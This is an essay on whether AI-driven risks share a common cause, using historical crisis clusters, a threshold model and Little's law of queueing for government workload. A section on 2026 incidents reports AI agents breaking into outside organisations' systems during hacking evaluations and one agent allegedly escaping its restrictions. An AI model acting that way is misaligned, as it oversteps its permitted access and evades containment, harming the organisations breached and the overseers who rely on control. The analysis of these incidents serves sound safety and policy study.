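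Their own figures also show that temperatures and grain yields were about the same in 1620–1650 as in 1600–1620, yet the worst of the crisis came in the later period, when grain prices tripled and deaths in war rose more than fourteenfold. They attribute this to feedback, in which war and famine killed farm workers and wrecked farms, so that food production fell by 13% without further cooling. If they are right, cold weather helped start the crisis, but the interaction of war, famine and farming made it catastrophic.

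Historians have objected for decades that the weather can't explain particular political events. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie, a pioneer of climate history, wrote in 1967 that it would be "quite absurd" to explain the Fronde by the bad weather of the 1640s. Parker replies that this caution was justified at the time, but that researchers now have far better evidence from tree rings, ice cores and written records. This evidence strengthens the case that the cold was real and widespread, but it does little to explain why French judges and nobles turned against the crown.

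The environmental historian Degroot argues that claims about climate and catastrophe are often exaggerated and take responsibility away from the people who made the decisions. Shortages can cause wars, but they can also lead people to build fairer institutions. Some societies did much better than others. A review in the magazine America of Parker's later book describes how Japanese leaders improved granaries and avoided foreign wars, while New England and New France had plenty of land for few people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and attribute them to trade, fertile land or sparse population.

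More recent work mostly treats climate as one cause among several. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a review of this research, gives the example of a large rebellion in Ottoman Anatolia in the 1590s, which broke out when the army requisitioned supplies from a region already suffering from drought, cold and famine. *Cascading impacts of the Maunder Minimum on rainfall and society* connects a weak phase of the sun with crop failures and famine in Korea, but also identifies a destructive war in the 1590s and later factional struggles as causes. Both cases fit the idea that stresses worsen each other's effects, so that the same requisition or factional struggle would have done much less damage after good harvests.

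Even if the cold was only part of the explanation, the crisis need not have been a coincidence, because many countries were also under pressure from population growth. Population had grown across much of Eurasia, and Parker notes that it had reached unprecedented and sometimes unsustainable densities in parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The seventeenth century is best classified as a partly common-cause cluster, in which shared stresses made many states fragile and local quarrels and feedbacks caused much of the remaining turmoil.

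### The 1970s and 2020–23

The crises of the 1970s had several separate triggers, with no single decision or process behind them. Poor harvests in 1972, including the Soviet Union's, pushed up the price of grain. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies because of the war between Israel and its neighbours, and in 1979 revolution in Iran disrupted supplies again. But years of fast growth and loose monetary policy had left the importing countries with little spare oil and rising inflation. American consumer prices were increasing by more than 7% a year in September 1973, the month before the embargo. The decade therefore combined separate triggers with a shared weakness, somewhat like 2008–09.

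The crises of 2020–23 began with two events that had no known common cause. A new virus emerged in China in late 2019, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Their effects then combined. Disrupted factories and shipping, and governments' emergency spending, had already helped push American inflation to 7.5% by January 2022. The war then made grain, gas and fertiliser more expensive, and governments that had borrowed to get through the pandemic had less money to offset the increases.

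The years 2020–23 could therefore qualify as a polycrisis even though they began as a coincidental cluster. Knowing how a cluster began matters for prevention. Preventing the pandemic would not have stopped the invasion of Ukraine, although it would have left Europe better able to cope with it. When two crises share a cause, acting on that cause could reduce both.

### Why the same stress had different results

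A shared driver can put many societies under pressure at once without producing the same outcome in all of them. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) draw on a database of more than 150 past crises from many regions and periods. They score each crisis's severity by counting how many of thirteen outcomes occurred, such as civil war, mass death or the fragmentation of the state. Some societies collapsed under environmental stress, while others kept their institutions intact under similar conditions. Several severe crises, including the fall of Russia's Romanov dynasty, occurred without major environmental stress.

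Early modern England and France had much the same climate, and both suffered political turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s. But their other major civil wars did not coincide, and unrest was not limited to the coldest years. The climate was milder between 1789 and 1870, yet France had several revolutions in that period, while England had none despite widespread poverty among industrial workers.

Hoyer and colleagues attribute the differences to three pressures that build up over decades. Living standards fall for most people. The number of wealthy or educated people seeking positions of power grows faster than the number of positions. The state also runs short of money and loses its ability to govern. Together, these pressures make people less willing to cooperate, so a drought or an assassination that a society without them would withstand can set off a breakdown.

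Both outcomes occurred under China's Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1911. In its first half there were serious droughts and famines, but state granaries distributed food and there was little unrest. The natural disasters of the nineteenth century were broadly similar, but by then population growth had left farmers short of land, corruption had weakened the granaries, and the civil service examinations had produced many frustrated candidates. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, failed the examinations for a senior post five times and led the Taiping rebellion, often described as the deadliest civil war in history.

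The Ottoman Empire survived a worse ordeal between the 1580s and 1630s, when drought, rebellion and disease reduced the population by half or more in parts of the empire. Irrigation works and food distribution systems kept running, and the state suppressed the rebellions. This was a success only in the sense that the state survived, since many of its people died.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that stress alone does not determine outcomes, but it gives less support to the particular explanation. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out how strong these effects are, and they chose their detailed cases to illustrate the framework. A database of crises will also contain relatively few societies that got through a bad drought without incident, which makes it hard to estimate how much a granary or a sound treasury reduced the risk.

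Differences in outcome are a poor reason to reject a common cause. If AI created the same challenge in twenty countries and only five had a crisis, the other fifteen might have had better institutions, more money or more luck.

### Tests for a common-cause cluster

Counting crises can show that they cluster more than they would by chance, but it cannot identify the cause. Three kinds of evidence help more, and they are strongest together.

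**A shared cause should have a traceable mechanism**, with a chain of steps from the driver to each challenge that researchers can check separately. In the seventeenth-century case, the step from cold weather to poor harvests is well supported, but the step from hunger to a particular revolt is much less so. The correlations that Zhang and colleagues found also weakened further along the chain, as expected if people partly adapted. The mechanism should also be specific enough that investigators could show it to be false, as they could with the claim that "this attack required software that could find flaws without human help." "Technology made the world more complex" is of little use as an explanation because it would fit almost every modern crisis.

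If challenges share a driver, they should begin after it reaches the level that the mechanism requires, and earlier in places it reaches first. They need not begin together, because some effects take longer than others. A single overlap between a rising trend and a run of crises is weak evidence, because many things rise in any decade. The evidence is stronger if the challenges follow repeated changes in the driver. Europe had two brief cold spells, around 1700 and 1750, and both brought small disturbances in harvests, prices and unrest, as we would expect if climate were the cause. Timing is harder to interpret for AI than for the weather, because wars, recessions and regulation can both change the pace of AI development and result from it.

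Problems that share a cause should ease when that cause weakens. Europe's recovery after 1660, as the climate warmed, is some of the best evidence for the climatic explanation of the seventeenth-century crisis. It is still ambiguous, because so many people had died that the survivors would have had more food per head even without warmer summers. In 2023 the World Health Organization ended its emergency for Covid-19 while the war in Ukraine continued, as one would expect of crises with separate causes.

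Failing this last test doesn't rule out a common cause, because some challenges outlast the process that produced them. If an AI system helped someone design a dangerous virus and the design became public, halting AI development the next day would not make the design secret again. A slowdown would therefore be most visible in how often new challenges arrive, while existing ones might ease slowly or not at all.

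## Which AI-driven challenges share a cause

Rising AI capability could contribute to cyberattacks, unemployment and disputes over the rights of AI systems, but to different degrees. A cyberattack requires little besides capable software, while a law giving AI systems rights must pass a legislature. The more a challenge depends on things other than capability, the less we can infer from its timing about when the others will arrive.

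### A threshold model

Suppose that each challenge arrives some time after AI capability passes a certain level, and that this delay differs between challenges. For a new weapon, the delay might be the time it takes to build a factory, and for job loss, the time employers need to reorganise their work. Nobody knows how fast capability will rise, and a mistake about the pace shifts all the predicted dates in the same direction, whereas a mistake about one delay shifts only the date for that challenge.

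The arithmetic is easiest if these uncertainties multiply the expected date:

$$T_i = m_i \times P \times D_i$$

Here T is the number of years until challenge i arrives and m is the best guess. P is the shared pace factor, which is one half if everything moves twice as fast as expected. D is the factor for that challenge's own delay. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the logarithms of P and D are independent, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_D, the correlation between the log arrival times of any two challenges is:

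$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

With a spread of 0.8 for the shared pace and 0.4 for the separate delays, the correlation is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16), or 0.8. A spread of 0.8 means the pace has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the best guess. For a spread of 0.4, the factor is 1.5.

When the correlation is this high, the date one challenge arrives helps predict when the others will. Suppose a government expects one challenge in year 10 and another in year 20, but the first arrives in year 5. Based on that alone, it should move its estimate for the second from year 20 to about year 11 or 12. If the dates were independent, the estimate would stay at year 20.

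The values 0.8 and 0.4 are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the separate delays were as uncertain as the pace, the correlation would be 0.5. Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about the pace is large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) point out in *Global Systemic Stresses* that this was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

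Challenges with correlated arrival dates can still arrive years apart. Suppose three challenges are due in years 10, 14 and 20 at the expected pace. The first and last are ten years apart, so officials could deal with them more or less in turn. At half that pace, they arrive in years 20, 28 and 40. At twice the expected pace, they arrive in years 5, 7 and 10, all within five years of each other. At four times the expected pace, they arrive in years 2.5, 3.5 and 5. With a spread of 0.8, the chance that the pace is at least twice as fast as expected is about 19%, and the chance that it is at least four times as fast is about 4%.

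The formula also works only if the delays shrink when the pace quickens, and some won't. Suppose the challenge due in year 20 requires 12 years of capability progress and then 8 years of construction. A fourfold speed-up cuts the 12 years to 3 but leaves the 8 unchanged, so the challenge arrives in year 11 instead of year 5. Fixed delays like this would keep some challenges apart in time even during an intelligence explosion.

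### What a capability threshold leaves out

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this rule could overlook a smaller system deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while catching a larger one that few institutions rely on. The same objection applies to the threshold model. Capability has to reach a certain level, but how widely people use a system can matter as much as how capable it is.

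Some harms also come from AI that is not capable enough. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes between risks that arise when a model succeeds at something people don't want and risks that arise when it fails at something they do want. The threshold model covers only risks from success. If a bank relies on a system that invents facts, a more capable system could reduce the harm, although more banks might then use one.

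AI capabilities advance at different rates, and recent progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming. A challenge that depends on good judgment in messy situations could therefore develop more slowly than one that depends on code, which would weaken the correlation between them.

### How directly each challenge depends on capability

The table ranks six challenges by how much they depend on AI capability, starting with the most dependent. The order is a matter of judgment, especially in the middle.

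| Challenge | What rising capability provides | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Software that finds and exploits flaws | Very little, since most targets are already online |
| Biological weapons | Expert knowledge for people who lack it | Materials, laboratory work and someone who intends harm |
| Damage to public reasoning | Cheap and convincing falsehoods | Platforms that spread them and people who believe them |
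| Job loss | Systems that do a job for less money | Employers' adoption, labour law and demand for the product |
| Concentration of power | Mass surveillance, and staff who never refuse an order | Someone placed to seize control, and weak courts and legislatures |
| Status of digital minds | Systems that seem to have feelings | Philosophy, public opinion and law |

Biological weapons rank second because few steps remain between a finished weapon and harm. In Chin's classification, a malicious person deliberately uses a capable model, and the harm follows directly. But someone still has to make and release the weapon, and that physical work could delay this challenge when it would not delay a cyberattack.

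It is harder to say whether job loss shares a cause with the other challenges. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that one in four people work in occupations exposed to displacement by AI. Exposure means that AI could affect the job. Employers may take years to act on that, or may use AI to expand output with the same staff. A recession could bring the layoffs forward even if AI stopped improving.

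The status of digital minds is the challenge least closely tied to advances in AI capability. Greater capability would not settle whether a system has experiences, because a system might do excellent work without having any. Governments could also face the question early, without further technical progress, if millions of people became attached to chatbots.

This variation affects the correlation. If the spread of the separate delay is 0.3 for cyberattacks and 1.2 for digital minds, and the shared spread is still 0.8, the correlation between the two is about 0.5 instead of 0.8. The six challenges are therefore unlikely to all arrive close together, but those near the top of the table could.

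The delays may not be fully independent, however. Rivalry between the United States and China, for example, could discourage precautions against cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons at once. Politics would then be a second shared cause, and the arrival dates would be more correlated than AI capability alone would make them.

A shared cause also doesn't imply a shared solution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so that humanity either fails and loses control, or succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. The paper argues that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The table supports the first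 point, since a cyberattack requires AI much less capable than superintelligence.

### From software flaws to outages

One challenge can also trigger another, and a chain of this kind may have begun in late 2026. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that in the final of a 2025 competition, seven autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. It argues that people's ability to test and install fixes has not improved as much.

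Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly twenty times as many as in the previous November. That month, a series of outages disrupted airlines, banks and offices. Cybersecurity experts told The Business Times (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*) that companies were installing urgent fixes in core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this was itself a source of failure.

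The link from repairs to outages is the weakest part of the chain. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* collects the companies' differing explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft's explanation fits the domino account best, because it said that a network change had exposed a defect in a fix it began installing over the summer.

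Better evidence comes from October, when AI systems helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language for building websites. The US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. These emergency measures affected banks, airlines, telecommunications and government services, so the discovery led to disruption without anyone having to attack.

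Alf Rehn, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, suggests in ADD's *AI and the Polycrisis* (2026) that the response to flaws is creating further weaknesses. If hurried repairs introduce new flaws, which AI then finds and companies hurriedly repair, the process becomes a feedback loop. The loop continues indefinitely only if each repair introduces at least one new flaw on average, which seems unlikely. If 1,000 repairs introduce 50 new flaws, and repairing those introduces two or three more, the loop adds about 53 repairs and then stops. Even a loop that stops takes up the time of the people who install the repairs.

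A loop between two other challenges in the table could be harder to stop than the one in software. Lawrence and colleagues warn that governments could use AI for mass surveillance and to control information. People who know less about what their government is doing are less able to resist it, which would let the government take still more control over information. This loop has no equivalent to the finite stock of software flaws, which eventually runs out. It is more speculative than the software loop, though, and courts, elections and foreign news could interrupt it.

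### Stress, trigger or conduit

Lawrence and colleagues list the "propagation of artificial intelligence" among 14 global stresses. By their count, AI weakens six of nine global systems: infrastructure, the economy, world order, governance, energy and food. Climate heating also affects six, and no stress on the list affects more. They caution that the count does not measure how severe the effects are.

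AI does not fit neatly into their distinction between stresses and triggers. They define a stress as a process that takes years or decades and a trigger as an event that takes seconds to weeks, and they recommend watching stresses because these move slowly enough to track. AI's abilities change markedly within months, which falls between the two, so officials might still be collecting last year's figures when the next change arrives.

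AI can also act as a trigger. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that causes a widespread blackout. It contrasts this with slow erosion, such as polarisation that grows as social media algorithms and public opinion interact. The blackout would be over in days, while the polarisation could continue for years without any single event that people would recognise as a crisis.

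A *conduit* is something that carries a failure from one place to another. Hacker and colleagues say that if many institutions relied on the same language model, a bias in its output would affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Separate models trained on similar data could also fail together, for example by making the same trades during a market panic. In both cases the systems share a weakness, as genetically identical corn plants do.

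Failures that spread through something many systems share, such as a widely used model, can coincide even when AI capability is not rising. They would also need a different remedy from challenges caused by rising capability. Using models from several suppliers would limit the damage from one faulty model, but it would not slow the general rise in capability.

A fast-moving stress is the most useful of the three descriptions for understanding the timing of challenges, because it explains how one process could weaken several systems at once. But "propagation" combines capability and adoption, which the threshold model separates. Rehn's criticism also applies here. He objects that enthusiasts and pessimists both picture AI as one powerful system, when it actually consists of many flawed agents doing different things. If he is right, some of the challenges will depend less on how good the best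 model is than on how many mediocre models people use.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 seem at first to share a cause. AI agents at several companies gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) recounts how cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI became public in less than three weeks. A case involving Google followed in September.

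Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The account of the January incident comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

| Company and incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April at the earliest | 30 July |
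| Google, three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI, an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI, the AI platform Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Summer | 4 August |
| Meta, one company | By early August | 5 August |

The disclosures are much closer together in time than the incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their announcements within 15 days of each other, but the incidents in the table go back to January. A count of news reports would show a sudden increase in late July, when several of the break-ins were already months old.

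One explanation for the cluster is shared capability. Models at rival companies had become good enough at hacking to break into real systems, so an accidental internet connection could now lead to serious harm, as the threshold model predicts. Capability must be part of the explanation, because a much weaker model with the same connection would have achieved nothing. But the incidents varied widely in difficulty. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as involving state-of-the-art abilities, while some of the others took much less skill, and older models might have managed those given the opportunity.

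A second possible shared cause is Irregular, a startup that tests models for several AI companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Google's incidents also occurred in Irregular's tests. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. These cases appear to share a cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence about AI.

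Irregular does not account for all of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. EDRM attributes Moonshot's case to overly broad permissions, not the kind of setup errors that affected Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute running the British test had given the model internet access on purpose.

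The news probably arrived close together because one disclosure led to another. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed the break-ins until then. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, about one in 23,500. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it then encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews. Journalists also contributed, with Meta confirming its case after a report in The Information and Google disclosing its incidents after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

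Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make it much less likely that the problem is limited to one or two companies. But they don't show that it began everywhere at once, because more thorough searches of company records would also turn up more incidents.

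Even the number of incidents is uncertain. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions but had made only 27 of them public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested the claim, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). That reply helps OpenAI's defence, but the incidents at its rivals give it some support.

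On balance, capability made the incidents possible, errors by the contractor, Irregular, explain why several companies had similar ones, and the chain of disclosures explains why the public heard about them in one summer. Irregular says that it has no open issues, so similar break-ins at companies with properly isolated tests would strengthen the case for shared capability. California's complaint describes one example that points this way, alleging that an OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions again on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. The pauses in training that followed some incidents could provide further evidence, but only if companies keep looking for break-ins just as carefully.

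### Whether other challenges moved too

All of these incidents involve one kind of challenge, controlling AI agents that can hack. They come from the top of the table, where challenges depend most directly on AI capability. A full common-cause cluster would also require changes in other areas, such as employment, the courts and electricity.

The court cases provide only weak evidence. California's lawsuit resulted from the Hugging Face attack, so it is a domino effect rather than a separate arrival. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting. That dispute concerns a company's duty to report what its users write and could have arisen with a much less capable chatbot.

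The figures that Lawrence and colleagues give for jobs and electricity are also inconclusive. The estimate that one in four people work in exposed occupations measures exposure rather than job losses. The 160% rise in data centres' energy demand by 2030 is a forecast.

These measures would be unlikely to move in the same month even if AI were driving all of them. Companies build data centres to train future models, so electricity demand can rise before capability does. Layoffs come after employers have adopted a system, and court cases come after someone has suffered harm. A fairer test would check for changes in each measure after its own expected delay.

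In the threshold model, the correlation describes how the challenges' arrival dates would vary together across many possible futures. It cannot be observed directly, because each challenge has only one actual arrival date, but expert forecasts offer an indirect way to estimate it. If news of faster AI progress led experts on weapons, employment and law to move their forecast dates earlier by a similar proportion, that would suggest they see capability as the main constraint. If only cybersecurity experts changed their dates, the delays specific to each challenge would probably matter more than the shared pace of AI progress.

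## How speed raises the number of challenges open at once

Governments could manage even closely spaced challenges if they settled each one before the next arrived. That depends on how often challenges arrive and how long each takes to handle. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, combines these two quantities in a short formula.

### Little's law

The formula is called Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof of it in 1961. The average load, L, equals the arrival rate, λ, times the average handling time, W:

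$$L = \lambda W$$

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains the law with a supermarket. Dividing the total hours that customers spend in the shop during a day by the length of the day gives the average number of customers in the shop. Dividing the same total by the number of customers gives the average length of a visit. The average number of customers in the shop is therefore the average length of a visit multiplied by the number of customers per hour, which is the arrival rate.

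The law holds exactly for records of a finite period, even if customers arrive in rushes and whatever order the staff serve them in. Handling time includes the time an item sits untouched, so if ministers ignore a challenge for a year, its handling time grows by a year. But the law only describes what has already happened, and applying it to the future requires guessing the arrival rate and the handling time.

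Suppose twelve challenges arrive over forty years, or 0.3 a year, and each takes two years to handle. An average of 0.6 challenges are then open at any moment. If the challenges arrive independently at a steady rate, the number open at once follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of four or more.

| Twelve challenges arrive over | Handling time | Average load | Chance of four or more open at a given moment |
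|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2 years | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 | 85% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 3 | 35% |
| 4 years | about 10 weeks | 0.6 | 0.3% |

The first two rows contain the same challenges and the same amount of work. A government that could handle three challenges at once would almost never be overloaded in the first case and would usually be overloaded in the second. Halving the handling time would help a lot, but the government would have to work ten times as fast to cancel a tenfold speed-up.

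These percentages apply to a single moment. The chance that four challenges are open together at some point in the forty years is roughly one in five, so brief overlaps of this size can happen even in a slow period.

Assuming a steady rate overstates the load at first, because nothing is open when the four years begin and the load takes two years to reach six. If AI progress kept speeding up, more of the twelve challenges would arrive near the end, and the peak would be higher than six.

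Challenges with a common driver probably don't arrive independently. If the twelve came in groups of three, the average number open at once would stay the same, but in the forty-year case the chance of four or more being open at a given moment would rise from 0.3% to about 1.8%. In the four-year case that chance would fall from 85% to 59%, because there would be quiet spells between groups, but the chance of nine or more would roughly double, from 15% to 32%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how often the highest numbers of challenges would be open at once.

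The example also assumes that challenges don't affect one another, so its count could be too low or too high. If the same few officials had to deal with all of them and each challenge took three years instead of two, the number open at once would rise from six to nine. But a single law might settle two or three challenges at once.

### How long governments take

Two years per challenge is an illustrative figure. Recent laws and treaties on AI give some idea of how realistic it is.

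| Response | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of the most advanced models | Bill, March 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Council of Europe's convention on AI | First meeting of negotiators, April 2022 | Opened for signature September 2024 | 2 years 5 months, before ratification |

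The European Union adopted its AI law in 2024 but has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date.

These intervals only approximate handling times. A challenge may need attention long before anyone drafts a bill, and the rules may prove inadequate once they apply. Some protection can also come early. The EU's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, well before the main duties.

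GPT-4 came out in March 2023, while European lawmakers were still debating the Act. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. By November 2026, the best models could do tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, several hundred times as long. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different editions of METR's measurements.

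Some laws stay relevant despite progress on this scale. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, can apply equally well to weak and strong systems. A law built around particular uses is more vulnerable. The AI Act began that way, focusing on concerns such as facial recognition, before lawmakers revised it to cover general-purpose models. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said recently that when they adopted it, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

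In September 2026, the New York Times article *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (Satariano and Kang, also published in The Indian Express) reported that many governments were struggling to keep up with AI. It draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and calls the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever. It offers no measurement to support that comparison, and people who work on AI policy are probably more worried about it than most officials. Darren Jones, a British MP who used to work on the subject in government, told the reporters that governments "consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months".

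The article's examples of specific delays are better evidence. The AI Act provides for a 60-member scientific panel to advise on advanced models, but its members were not in place until June 2026. The European Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether regulators could act when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July.

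U.S. Representative Lori Trahan learned in April that Anthropic considered its latest model, Mythos, too dangerous to release publicly. She approached a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, that day, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others didn't want to regulate an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone, and companies lobbied heavily. Drafting the bill took much less time than seeking agreement on it.

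Governments can move much faster when they already have the powers they need. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in a "flash crash" that many people blamed partly on automated trading. Five weeks later, the financial regulator approved new automatic pauses in trading.

Little's law applies separately to quick and slow responses, and the slow ones account for most of the load. Suppose that six of the twelve challenges take half a year each and the other six take three and a half years. The average is still two years, and the load over a busy four-year period is still about six, but the slow challenges account for more than five of the six. Making the quick responses instantaneous would reduce the load by less than one. If all twelve took as long as the high-risk duties in the AI Act, all twelve would still be open at the end of the four years.

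### What spreads challenges out

Natural delays between challenges reduce the load only if they are long enough relative to the time each challenge takes to handle. Two challenges that arrive a year apart still overlap for a year if each takes two years to handle. If both took as long as the AI Act, they would need to arrive almost seven years apart to avoid overlapping.

Some delays come from experiments that nobody can safely rush. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, but that took more than two decades because each round took place on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. Factory construction also delays new weapons and robots.

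Progress is also uneven within a profession. Current systems can sort legal requests by subject, a task with a clear right answer, much more reliably than they can judge which argument to make in a court filing. If such gaps last for years, regulators could deal with automated paperwork before automated legal advice.

Regulation spreads challenges out over time. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, so AI tends to enter medical care one approved product at a time. But each review takes officials' time, so this staggering moves some of the load to the regulator.

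### What bunches them together

Challenges bunch together partly because a single general-purpose model can cross several thresholds at once. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. They argue that useful products still take a lot of work at every step. But each step also makes many uses easier at the same time, including harmful ones, so a fraudster and a hacker can start using the same new model on the same day.

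Rivals also copy each other quickly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A three-month lead is about a seventh of the time from the introduction of New York's bill to its effective date. The leading company's model would therefore give governments some warning, but usually not enough to put a law in place before similar models spread.

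A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Officials may then need to strengthen every likely target instead of negotiating with one company. Publishing weights can therefore increase both the number of challenges that arrive together and the time each takes to handle. It also gives defenders the same tools, which could shorten some responses, especially in software security.

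### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that natural delays will be long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its main economic and social effects to take decades even if AI progress doesn't stall. They argue that these effects depend on people using AI, which happens in steps, each with its own speed limit: new methods have to become products, individuals and firms have to adopt those products, and they then have to reorganise their work around them.

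Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors into buildings designed for steam power. The gains came when they redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

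Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

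They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If different industries take different lengths of time to go from trying AI to relying on it, the resulting challenges will arrive over many years even if the technology improves suddenly.

This argument is strongest for job losses and other economic effects, because those require firms to change how they work. It is much weaker for attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2026 essay that attackers can cause harm without slow organisational change. They still doubt that AI makes disaster likely, because defenders can use AI too and biological attacks still require materials, equipment and practical skill.

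Even when adoption is slow, people and institutions may have to make decisions about AI early. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by the same two authors, explains why AI feels faster than earlier technologies. People adopted the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved, so they had time to learn. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people the day it is released, and each of them must immediately decide whether to use it. Similarly, a school or court may need rules on AI-written work years before it reorganises anything around the technology.

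### The reply from those who expect an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept most of this history and still disagree about the pace. An AI company can use its systems in its own research before hospitals or factories adopt them. If those systems speed up the next round of research, AI could pass many thresholds while most of the economy is still adapting to the first. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that companies might soon build a system able to develop its own successor, and that this would "utterly transform the economy".

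Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says the central disagreement is whether AI developers can keep making progress in the laboratory or whether each advance has to wait for lessons from wide use of the previous one. The answer may differ by field. Programmers can test new code within minutes, but a system meant to run a hospital can learn only a limited amount without working in one.

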